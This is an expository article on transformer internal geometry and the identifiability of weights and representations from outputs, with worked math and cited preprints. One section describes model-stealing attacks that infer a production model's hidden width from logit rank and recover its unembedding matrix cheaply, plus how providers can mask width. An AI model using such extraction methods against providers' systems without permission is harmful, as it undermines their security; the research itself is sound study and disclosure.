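# What the Internal Geometry of Language Models Reveals About How They Produce Outputs, and the Limits of Identifiability

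## How a language model computes, and what it means for a property to be identifiable

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a continuation according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. The model computes the probabilities by doing arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Some of these numbers, called weights or parameters, are set during training and stay the same for every later input. The others, called activations, are intermediate results that the model computes anew for each input.

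A list of 2,880 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, so researchers can ask how far it lies from another point, at what angle, and on what surface. The answers make up a model's internal geometry. Much of the work on it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out from a trained network's numbers how the network does what it does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One difficulty is that different networks, like different programs, can behave identically. If two networks return the same probabilities on every possible input, outside testing can't show which of them is running, so it can't establish any internal fact on which they differ. Which facts those are depends on how the model is built.

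### One prediction, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of vectors. The equations below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The sizes are for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

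The model first splits a text such as "Water boils at 100 degrees" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. It then looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix. The row is a vector $x_i$ of 2,880 numbers, where $i$ is the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every layer adds its result to it. The model has 36 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Before each block, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard magnitude (the equations omit this normalization).

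Attention moves information between positions. A block contains many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head uses four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a short query vector, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each position $j$ up to $i$ into a key vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$, gives a score for the pair. Softmax, a function that makes any list of scores positive and scales them to add up to one, then converts the scores into proportions $a_{ij}$. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head carries over from each position:

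$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{i\cdot} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q (X W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the stack of vectors up to position $i$. At the last token of the example, a head might put most of its proportion on "Water" and add some function of that word's vector to the vector for "degrees". Researchers call the $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but they are activations because they change with every input. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads with vectors of length 64, and groups of these heads share keys and values, so each layer has only 8 sets of keys and values.

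The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{in}) W_{out}$. The outputs of $g$ are the neurons' activations. Each neuron has an input direction (a column of $W_{in}$) and an output direction (a row of $W_{out}$), and it adds its output direction, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices could be multiplied into one. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 feed-forward networks, and a small selector picks four of them for each token, so only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights are used for any one token.

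After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into 201,088 scores called logits, one logit $z_t$ per token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Every block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every head and feed-forward block. Ferrando and colleagues point out that the logits are therefore also a sum, with one term for each component. This lets a researcher calculate how much a given head added directly to the logit of "Celsius". The direct contribution is only part of the head's role, because its output also changes what later layers compute.

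### Geometry of activations and of weights

Researchers often start describing the geometry of activations with a table of similarities. They feed the model $P$ inputs, record one layer's activation vector for each, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $H$. The product $H^\top H$, called the representational similarity matrix, contains the inner product of every pair of vectors, which depends on both their lengths and the angle between them. The preprint *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this matrix as its main description of geometry because many standard measures for comparing networks depend on the activations only through it. Other researchers look for particular shapes, such as a direction along which a property varies, a subspace that a group of heads uses, or a curve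 or ring on which related inputs lie.

Weights also have geometry, because a neuron's input and output directions and the rows of the embedding matrix are all vectors in the same 2,880-dimensional space as the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have output directions nearly opposite to their input directions. Such a neuron subtracts from the stream roughly what it responds to, and they suggested that it may delete information that an earlier layer added. Deletion is an interpretation of the measured angle, and the same paper allows that such a neuron may delete information only under certain conditions.

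Single coordinates of the residual stream mean little by themselves, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. Rotation preserves angles and distances, which is one reason to prefer them to coordinates. Rotating the neuron activations, however, would in general change the output, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately. There is therefore more reason to think an individual neuron means something.

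### What an observer can see

At the first level of access, an observer sees the model's output probabilities. Some commercial services provide these. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation lists an option that returns log-probabilities along with the text. An observer who gets only text must estimate the probabilities by drawing many samples. At the second level, the observer also sees activations from some or all layers, on inputs she chooses. At the third level, she has the full weights and, with enough computing power, can compute the output probabilities and every activation for any input.

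These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but authors use the terms inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts both log-probabilities and hidden activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call records but none of the model's internals. It is safer to name a level by what the observer sees. The level of access matters in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often give outside evaluators of frontier models only black-box access, so those evaluators must base any conclusions about a model's inner workings on its behaviour.

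Permission to read a model's activations is separate from permission to change them. In an intervention, a researcher overwrites an activation during the computation and records the effect on the output. This can answer questions that cannot be answered by only recording activations.

### Function, algorithm, implementation

Ask how a model produced an answer, and three rather different things might count as a reply.

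The function is the complete mapping from inputs to output probabilities, including inputs that nobody has tried. It does not specify the steps that produce those probabilities. The algorithm is the sequence of steps, described without reference to the parts that carry them out. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ by adding them in turn, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Both compute the same function, but with different algorithms. The implementation is the particular set of weights, neurons and heads that carry out the algorithm, and one algorithm can have many implementations. In the simplest case, swapping two neurons together with all their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights but not the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) opens its survey of the subject with this example.

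Strictly speaking, only the algorithm and the implementation describe a process, and the function is what that process achieves. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one level to support a claim about another. For example, people sometimes argue that two models "reason" alike because their test scores are equal, though equal scores do not even establish that the models have the same function.

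### When a property is identifiable

Let $\theta$ stand for a complete setting of the weights of some architecture, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the function that a model with those weights computes. All the settings that yield one and the same function $f$ form a set, which mathematicians call the fiber of $f$. A property $P$ of the weights can be inferred from the function only if it takes the same value everywhere on each fiber:

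$$\rho(\theta) = \rho(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; P(\theta) = P(\theta')$$

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026), a single-author preprint about simplified attention networks, states the condition in this form. It concludes that, in safety arguments, behavioural tests can support a claim about a model's internal computation only if they distinguish the weights for which the claim is true from those for which it is false. More generally, a property is identifiable from an observation, behavioural or otherwise, if every model that fits the observation has the same value of that property.

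For example, a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might take a number $x$, compute a hidden activation $h = bx$, and output $ah$, so that $f(x) = abx$. It computes $6x$ whether $(a, b)$ is $(2, 3)$ or $(1, 6)$. The product $ab$ is identifiable from a single test at $x = 1$, but the individual weights are not identifiable, because $a$ could be any nonzero number as long as $b = 6/a$. We can still tell from the outputs that both weights are nonzero and have the same sign, but not which is larger.

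The two copies have different hidden activations, and therefore different geometry. For the inputs 1 and 2, the first copy's activations are 3 and 6 and the second copy's are 6 and 12, so every entry of the second copy's similarity matrix is four times as large. An observer can tell the copies apart by recording $h$ just once, at $x = 1$.

Identifiability also depends on what the observer already knows. If she knows that $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers greater than 1 and that $a$ is smaller, $(2, 3)$ is the only pair that gives the function $6x$. Without that knowledge, if the function is zero everywhere, she learns only that at least one factor is zero. So a claim that a property "cannot be identified" is incomplete unless it specifies the observation and the class of models under consideration.

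The same structure appears in less contrived systems. If $a$ and $b$ are matrices, the function still depends only on their product, and in the attention formula above, the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives another example, a network of five noisy on-off units, two of which the experimenter cannot record. Each unit has a fidelity, which measures how reliably it passes on its signal. Recordings of the other three units, however long, depend on the two hidden fidelities only through their product. Setting one of the hidden units by hand once is enough to distinguish networks that the recordings cannot.

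### What finite and noisy evidence can resolve

The definition assumes that the observer knows the whole function exactly, but real observers have a limited number of measurements, which are often noisy. Suppose the output $6x$ comes with random error of about 0.1. A hundred readings at $x = 1$ reduce the error in the estimate of $ab$ to about 0.01, but no number of readings can determine $a$ alone. Now add a third weight, so that $f(x) = abx + 10^{-9}cx^2$. The function determines $c$ exactly, but even an observer who already knew $ab$ would need about $10^{16}$ readings at $x = 1$ to estimate $c$ to within 1. In practice, the observer can't estimate $c$ any more than $a$, even though unlimited readings would determine $c$ and not $a$.

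Konda shows the effect in a three-layer attention network with 96 weights. Near the setting he studies, the weights can vary in 96 independent directions, of which 52 change the function and 44 do not. Standard double-precision arithmetic, with an ordinary cutoff for what counts as zero, detects only 40 of the 52 because the effects of the other 12 on the output are too small. In a smaller test, with every weight known except one, raising the noise from about $10^{-10}$ to about $10^{-7}$ increased the typical error in the recovered value from 0.5% to 131%. These networks lack several parts of a real transformer, and Konda put their query and key matrices close to zero, where sensitivity is worst. It is unknown how often trained models are near such points. Even so, when changing the weights barely changes the outputs, the size of the effect is not enough to tell whether the weights are redundant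 or the test is too weak.

He and colleagues put both limits on one scale. For a claim about a mechanism, they define an information distance $D^*$. This is the average evidence per trial, under the best experimental plan, that distinguishes the true mechanism from whichever mechanism is hardest to rule out among those that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, a procedure that keeps its error rate to $\alpha$ will accept the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however much data it collects. If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure with the same error limit that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. For a 5% error rate, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3, so a distance of 0.01 requires at least about 300 trials on average, and a distance of 0.0001 at least about 30,000.

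Their clearest example is a pair of small networks that compute the same function. In one, a recurrent network, the input signal reaches the output through all the other units; in the other, it travels along a single chain. When the experimenter sets the input and reads the output at the moment the response arrives, the two networks have identical output probabilities, and $D^*$ for the claim that the units of the recurrent network work as an integrated whole is exactly zero. If the experimenter records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. The example proves that behaviour sometimes provides no evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't show how often, because the networks are tiny and were designed to match.

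### Two separate questions

Two questions about identifiability are easy to confuse. The first is which facts about a model's weights, activations and computational steps can be inferred from its input-output function, or from a sample of it. The second is whether those internals, once observed, determine a single description of how the model computes its outputs.

Having a model's weights settles the first question for that model, because a researcher can look up $a$ and $b$ instead of inferring them. The second question remains open, because even a single attention block has more than one exact description. The original formulation joins the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues describe the same block as independent heads, each adding its own result to the residual stream. The two descriptions always give the same numbers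 but list different steps. This difference is harmless because each description can be translated into the other. A difference is serious when two descriptions attribute a behaviour to different components or intermediate quantities and both pass researchers' tests. More access to the model does not help then, because the researcher already has all its numbers but lacks a criterion for choosing between descriptions that fit.

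## What output probabilities reveal about the final layer and the model's size

The last step of a language model is the easiest to infer from its outputs because it is a single matrix multiplication, whereas the earlier layers are nonlinear. Therefore, if two models give the same logits for every text, their final activations can differ only in a restricted way.

Let $h(c)$ be a model's final activation at the last token of a text $c$. It is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, the length of its residual-stream vectors (2,880 in gpt-oss-120b). Let $u_t$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, so the token's logit is the dot product $u_t \cdot h(c)$. Let a second model of the same width have final activations $h'(c)$ and unembedding columns $u'_t$.

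### Why equal logits leave only a linear map

Lee and Kondor (2026), in the preprint *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a clean statement of the theorem. Suppose that the two models have equal logits for every text, that the first model's activations span the $d$-dimensional space (they don't all fit into a subspace of fewer dimensions), and that both unembedding matrices have rank $d$, which means that the token vectors span the space too. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix $M$ such that, for every text and every token,

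$$h'(c) = M\,h(c), \qquad u'_t = M^{-\top} u_t$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $M$. The second model's unembedding matrix undoes whatever $M$ does to the activations.

The proof needs only linear algebra. Because the first model's token vectors span the space, some $d$ of them are linearly independent. The second model's vectors for the same tokens must be independent as well. If some weighted sum of them were zero, the same weighted sum of logits would be zero for every text, in both models. The corresponding sum of the first model's token vectors would then be perpendicular to all of its activations. Since those activations span the space, that sum would have to be zero, which contradicts the independence of the vectors. Now make the $d$ vectors the rows of two square matrices, $U$ for the first model and $U'$ for the second. Equal logits mean that $U'h'(c) = U h(c)$,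 and $U'$ is invertible, so

$$h'(c) = U'^{-1}U\,h(c).$$

The matrix $M = U'^{-1}U$ is the same for every text. Equal logits also require $u'_t \cdot M h(c) = u_t \cdot h(c)$ for every text, so $u'_t = M^{-\top}u_t$ for all tokens, including those outside the chosen $d$.

The argument doesn't depend on how the models compute their final activations. One could have 36 layers and the other 100, and a single matrix would still map the final activations of one to those of the other. Conversely, any invertible $M$ produces a second set of activations and token vectors with the same logits, so the theorem can't be made stronger without further assumptions.

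Observers usually see probabilities, though, and softmax discards some information about the logits. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, because adding one number to all of them changes nothing. A model can produce such a shift by adding the same vector $v$ to all its token vectors, since every logit then rises by $v \cdot h(c)$. Equal probabilities therefore fix the token vectors only up to a shared shift, $u'_t = M^{-\top}u_t + v$. The shift cancels in the differences $u_t - u_0$ between each token vector and that of some reference token. The proof works with these differences in place of the vectors, provided that the differences span the space. (Where the last layer also adds a constant to each token's logit, the activations can shift by a fixed vector too, and the map between models is affine.)

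The diversity condition requires that both the activations and the token differences span the space. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, credit the theorem under this condition to Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, specify that a model of width $d$ needs $d + 1$ tokens whose differences from one of them form an invertible matrix. For gpt-oss-120b, this means 2,881 suitable tokens out of 201,088. Liu, Gong and colleagues call the assumption mild, citing Roeder and colleagues' observation that random initialization and random training updates have practically no chance of producing exactly dependent vectors. This observation doesn't rule out near-dependence, which can still make directions undetectable in finite-precision outputs, as in Konda's attention network.

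### The same outputs with different angles

A two-dimensional example shows how much room $M$ leaves. Suppose that the first model's final activations for two texts are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. They are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. In the second model the first coordinate is three times as large and the second a third as large, which gives $(3, 1/3)$ and $(3, -1/3)$. The cosine is now

$$\frac{9 - 1/9}{9 + 1/9} \approx 0.98,$$

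and the two activations are only about 13 degrees apart. The token vectors undergo the opposite change. A token vector of $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2/3, 3)$, and the token's logits for the two texts are 3 and 1 in both models. Someone who measured cosines would conclude that the two texts have little in common inside the first model and are nearly identical inside the second, although no output distinguishes the models.

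Which geometric facts remain true depends on which maps we have to allow for. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in the preprint *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the maps that preserve them, and the table below follows their ordering. Rotations here include mirror reflections.

| Property of the final activations | Any invertible linear map | Rotation with uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
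|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions they span | survives | survives | survives |
| Points on one line, parallel directions | survives | survives | survives |
| Whether a linear probe can read a property | survives | survives | survives |
| Angles and cosines | changes | survives | survives |
| Lengths and distances | changes | changes | survives |

A linear probe can read the same properties from both models because its weights can change along with the activations. If the weight vector $w$ reads a property from the first model, $M^{-\top}w$ gives the same scores in the second. Training may still find that probe more easily in one model than in the other. Yao and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on large probe weights depends on the length of the weight vector, so it gives different results after a general linear map.

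Lee and Kondor asked which other families of simple probes are stable in this sense. They require a family to have finitely many adjustable coefficients, and every affine change of coordinates must turn each of its probes into another probe in the family. Among continuous functions, the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree one. In one test, they rewrote a quadratic probe on 64-dimensional data for 20 random changes of coordinates, and it reproduced its original scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A probe restricted to 50 terms in the original coordinates, and to the same 50 after the change, did far worse than always guessing the average. So if a property depends on "just a few coordinates" of the final activation in one copy of the model, in an equivalent copy it may depend on all of them.

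All of this assumes that the observer knows only that the model ends in a linear map. Real transformers usually rescale the final vector to a standard magnitude first, and knowing this narrows the possibilities. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a single-author preprint, explains why. The rescaled activations lie on a sphere, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid whose shape carries information about the unembedding matrix. If the activations cover enough of the sphere, the observer can determine them up to a rotation. Rotations preserve angles, so the angles between final activations become identifiable.

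However, common normalization layers also multiply each rescaled coordinate by a number learned in training. Tripling one of these numbers and dividing the matching entries of the unembedding matrix by three leaves every logit the same, as in the example above. Angles are therefore identifiable only if they are measured before this multiplication. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation should therefore specify the exact point in the network where the researcher reads it.

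### Choosing a way to measure angles

Cosines are among the most common measurements in interpretability, and they depend on the choice of inner product, a rule for computing lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one such rule, and applying an invertible matrix $A$ before taking the dot product gives another. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a principled choice, the causal inner product. They choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of the person it describes, have perpendicular directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) summarizes a version in which $A$ acts on the token vectors and $A^{-\top}$ on the activations.

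Their proposal also addresses a confusion between two kinds of direction. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to an activation, and they probe it by taking the dot product of an activation with a vector. Both vectors are lists of $d$ numbers, but Yao and colleagues stress that they change differently when the coordinates change. A steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$, while a probe vector $w$ becomes $M^{-\top}w$. If both are $(1, 1)$ in the first model of the example, they are $(3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 3)$ in the second, with a cosine of only about 0.22. A probe vector and a steering vector can therefore point in the same direction in one model and in different directions in another with the same outputs. An inner product converts one kind of vector into the other, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents the causal inner product as unifying them.

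The output probabilities are the same for every $A$, as Xiong notes, so they don't determine this choice. The judgement about which concepts are independent has to come from another source. An observer who believes on other grounds that the two activations in the example stand for independent concepts can weight the second model's first coordinate by $1/9$ and its second by 9. The activations are then perpendicular in both models. An observer with a different view of the concepts will get different angles, and the model's predictions can't be used to show that either observer is wrong.

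However, such angles can be identifiable if a researcher chooses the inner product by a rule that gives the same angles for every copy of the model. For example, one rule rescales the space until the token vectors are spread equally in all directions. The rescaling differs between copies, but it produces the same angles between token vectors in each. It is still an open question whether the angles given by this rule, rather than some other, correspond to anything we care about.

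### Models of different widths

Developers choose a model's width, and a model of width 3,000 may have the same output probabilities as one of width 2,000. Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to such pairs and drop the diversity condition.

Part of an activation may never affect the output. Suppose a model has width 3 and the third coordinate of every token vector is zero. The third coordinate of the activation can then be any function of the text without changing the logits. Deleting the third coordinate gives a model of width 2 with the same outputs.

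In the general case, any component of an activation that is perpendicular to all the token differences does not affect the output probabilities. Neither does any component of a token difference that is perpendicular to all the activations. Removing both leaves two subspaces of equal dimension, one for the activations and one for the token differences. Marconato and colleagues call this dimension the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models, whatever their widths, have the same output probabilities exactly when their effective complexities are equal and a matching pair of invertible linear maps connects the parts that remain. The removed parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

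This lets them ask which linear properties all models with the same probabilities must share. They mainly consider a text followed by a question, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if the relevant part of its activation after the question is the same affine function of its activation before the question for every text. A linear probe can then predict the model's answer from the activation before the question. Under the "all or none" theorem, if the directions involved lie within the parts that affect the probabilities, either every model with a given output distribution has the property or none does.

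Parallel directions are a more familiar example. The difference between the token vectors of "easy" and "easiest" tends to be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part that affects the output, two such differences are parallel exactly when some nonzero constant $\beta$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy} \mid c)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid c)} = \beta \,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid c)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid c)} \quad \text{for every text } c.$$

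This geometric property is a regularity in the model's predictions, so an observer with enough output probabilities could check it without seeing any internal numbers. In the part that does not affect the output, the same differences may be parallel in one model but not in another.

The theorem does not explain why researchers often find parallel differences when they plot vectors along their directions of greatest spread. The theory permits large distortions in the part of the vectors that doesn't affect the outputs, and these would hide the patterns in such plots. Marconato and colleagues therefore infer that the distortions are small in trained models. They suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or training method favours solutions with little distortion. The "all or none" result also doesn't establish which of the two to expect, so the hypothesis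 that language models represent concepts as directions needs separate evidence. The theorem covers only models with identical outputs and vocabularies.

### The width of a model shows in the rank of its logits

So far two models have been under comparison, but the same algebra lets an observer learn something about a single model from its outputs. Put the logits for $n$ texts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Z$, with one row per token. If $H$ is the matrix whose columns are the final activations for those texts, then

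$$Z = W_U^\top H.$$

$W_U$ and $H$ each have $d$ rows, so the rank of $Z$ is at most $d$, however many texts and tokens there are. The rank is exactly $d$ if both matrices have rank $d$. In a model of width 2 with token vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so all logit vectors lie in a plane. The logit vectors of gpt-oss-120b have 201,088 entries each, but they all lie in a subspace of 2,880 dimensions.

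Log-probabilities work as well as logits. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token from the others gives differences between logits, and the rank of a large enough table of these differences equals the effective complexity. When the diversity condition holds, this equals the model's width. Rounding errors make the rank of a measured table ambiguous. One therefore estimates it from the table's singular values, which measure the spread of the data along successive perpendicular directions, by counting those that come before a sharp drop.

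Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) checked this on six models with public weights in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of them, including an estimate of 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA 65B. For OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 and the true width is 768. Carlini and colleagues found that the model's final activations effectively use only 757 dimensions. The diversity condition therefore fails for practical purposes in this trained model, and ordinary output measurements cannot reveal eleven directions of its final layer.

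With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then measured five of the company's production models, whose architecture was secret. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed these widths and those of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. They report that OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the disclosure to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive.

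A provider can also make a model appear wider than it is. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding extra columns to its final matrix and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the predictions noticeably. Anyone who infers the width from the rank is assuming that the provider has not done this.

Width is also a poor guide to total size. Within a family of similar models, wider ones usually have more weights, but this may not hold across different designs. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880, compared with 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, but it has more than 15 times as many weights, most of them in its feed-forward networks. The rank of the logits does not reveal the number of layers, heads or feed-forward networks.

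### Recovering the unembedding matrix

The matrix $Z$ contains more than its rank. Its columns span the same subspace as the columns of $W_U^\top$, so any factorization of $Z$ into a tall matrix with $d$ columns and a wide one with $d$ rows gives the unembedding matrix up to an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$:

$$Z = (W_U^\top G)(G^{-1}H).$$

This is the linear ambiguity of the identifiability theorem again, now as a limit on what an observer can extract from one model.

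Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrices of ada and babbage in this sense, for less than 20 dollars in total. After they aligned each recovered matrix with the real one using the best $G$, the typical error per entry was $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for ada and $7 \times 10^{-4}$ for babbage. For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix differed from the true one by about $2 \times 10^{-2}$ in their tests on public models. They did not extract the other three models' matrices, to keep those weights secure.

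If the observer knows that the model normalizes its final activations, the ellipsoid argument reduces $G$ to a rotation. This removes about $d^2/2$ of the $d^2$ unknown numbers in $G$. No amount of data can recover the remaining rotation, because it never affects the logits. Carlini and colleagues note that they have an efficient method only for the weaker form of recovery, up to a general linear map.

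The width is much easier to measure than the matrix when the outputs are noisy. Khilar tested both measurements on an artificial model of width 64. Even with random noise as large as the logits, the singular values dropped most sharply after the 64th, which gave the correct width, but the error in the matrix grew in proportion to the noise. A provider who adds a little noise to the outputs may therefore partly protect the matrix while still revealing the width.

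Even a perfect copy of the unembedding matrix contains only a small fraction of a large model's weights. In gpt-oss-120b, the matrix has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or about 579 million, which is half a percent of all weights.

### What stays hidden below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the recovery of the final activations, which are known up to a rotation, to the layer before. They pointed to the nonlinearity of the earlier layers. Khilar argues that part of the difficulty is a limit on identifiability, which no better method would remove.

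His toy model has a residual stream of width 64, but the inputs to its one feed-forward block fill only 8 of the 64 dimensions. The block has 32 neurons. It computes

$$g = \text{norm}\big(x + W_2 \tanh(W_1 x)\big),$$

and an unembedding matrix turns $g$ into logits. The matrix $W_1$ has $32 \times 64 = 2{,}048$ entries. Since $x$ never leaves its 8-dimensional subspace, the effect of $W_1$ on the other 56 dimensions never comes into play. Changing it there alters the weights and leaves every output the same. This accounts for $32 \times 56 = 1{,}792$ of the 2,048 parameters, or 87.5%. Khilar changed the matrix substantially in these directions, and the logits agreed to about 14 decimal places, the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

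The number of neurons is not identifiable either. Khilar added two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights. This enlarged the block from 32 neurons to 34 without changing the outputs, because the two neurons' contributions cancel for every input. At best, an observer might find the smallest block that produces the same outputs, and even then only up to changes such as reordering the neurons.

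The final activations in this model span 40 dimensions, so the rank of the logits would suggest an ordinary linear layer of that size. But the activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions, much as a circle has one dimension but needs a plane to hold it. When Khilar estimated the surface's dimension from small neighbourhoods of points, he got 7 to 8, close to the true 8. Because this is far below 40, the outputs show that something nonlinear sits below the last layer, but they don't identify the block's weights.

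Khilar acknowledges that the main results are classical and that he has no impossibility theorem for realistic architectures. The 87.5% figure follows from his choice of 8 dimensions out of 64. If the inputs to a block filled the whole residual stream, this kind of hidden parameter would disappear. The toy model doesn't show how much of the stream a trained transformer uses at each layer. The cancelling neurons are a more general obstacle, because one can add such a pair to any ordinary feed-forward block, whatever its inputs.

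## Different weights that compute the same function

Khilar's cancelling neurons enlarge a network without changing its outputs. Most function-preserving changes, though, alter only the values of the weights. Many of these work whatever the original values are, because they follow from the way a transformer multiplies its matrices.

### Changes inside an attention head

An attention head's scores, $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ apart from a constant factor, depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. For any invertible matrix $A$ with $d_h$ rows and columns, where $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys, one can therefore make the replacement

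$$W_Q \to W_Q A, \qquad W_K \to W_K A^{-\top}$$

and every score stays the same, because $A$ and its inverse cancel.

Suppose that the residual stream and the queries both have two dimensions, and take

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrices are

$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

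For two tokens with residual vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the queries are the rows of the query matrix and the keys are the rows of the key matrix. In the first version, the queries are perpendicular and the keys are 45 degrees apart. In the second version, the queries are 45 degrees apart and the keys are perpendicular. Both versions give the same four scores, 2, 1, 0 and 1.

The matrix $A$ has four entries, and it stays invertible under small changes to any of them. The eight weights in this head's query and key matrices therefore have four free dimensions, which are independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. In general, a head's query and key matrices have $d_h^2$ free dimensions. Its value and output matrices have another $d_h^2$, since replacing $W_V$ with $W_V B$ and $W_O$ with $B^{-1} W_O$ leaves the product $W_V W_O$ unchanged. A head with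 vectors of length 64 has $2 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$ free dimensions in all.

In the preprint *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) points out that splitting attention into more heads reduces this redundancy. If $H$ heads share the model's width equally, the free dimensions make up $1/(2H)$ of the attention weights. This is half for a single head and about 4% for the 12 heads of GPT-2 Small.

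Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, because the block adds up their outputs. In models that share keys and values within groups of heads, all the heads in a group must use the same $A$ and $B$. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that these models therefore have one independent query-key change per group instead of one per head.

Some models add a fixed bias vector to every key. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) note in *Interfaces and Modules* that this vector can take any value without changing the model's output. It adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

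### How rotary position encoding restricts queries and keys

Many current models mark the position of a token by rotating its query and key vectors. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) pairs up the coordinates of these vectors and turns each pair in its own plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at a different speed. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens through a rotation matrix $R_{i-j}$:

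$$x_i W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

This matrix stands between $A$ and its inverse, so in general they no longer cancel. In the two-dimensional example, if the rotations at two positions differ by a quarter turn and the residual vector at both is $(1, 0)$, the original weights give a score of 0 and the altered weights give a score of 2.

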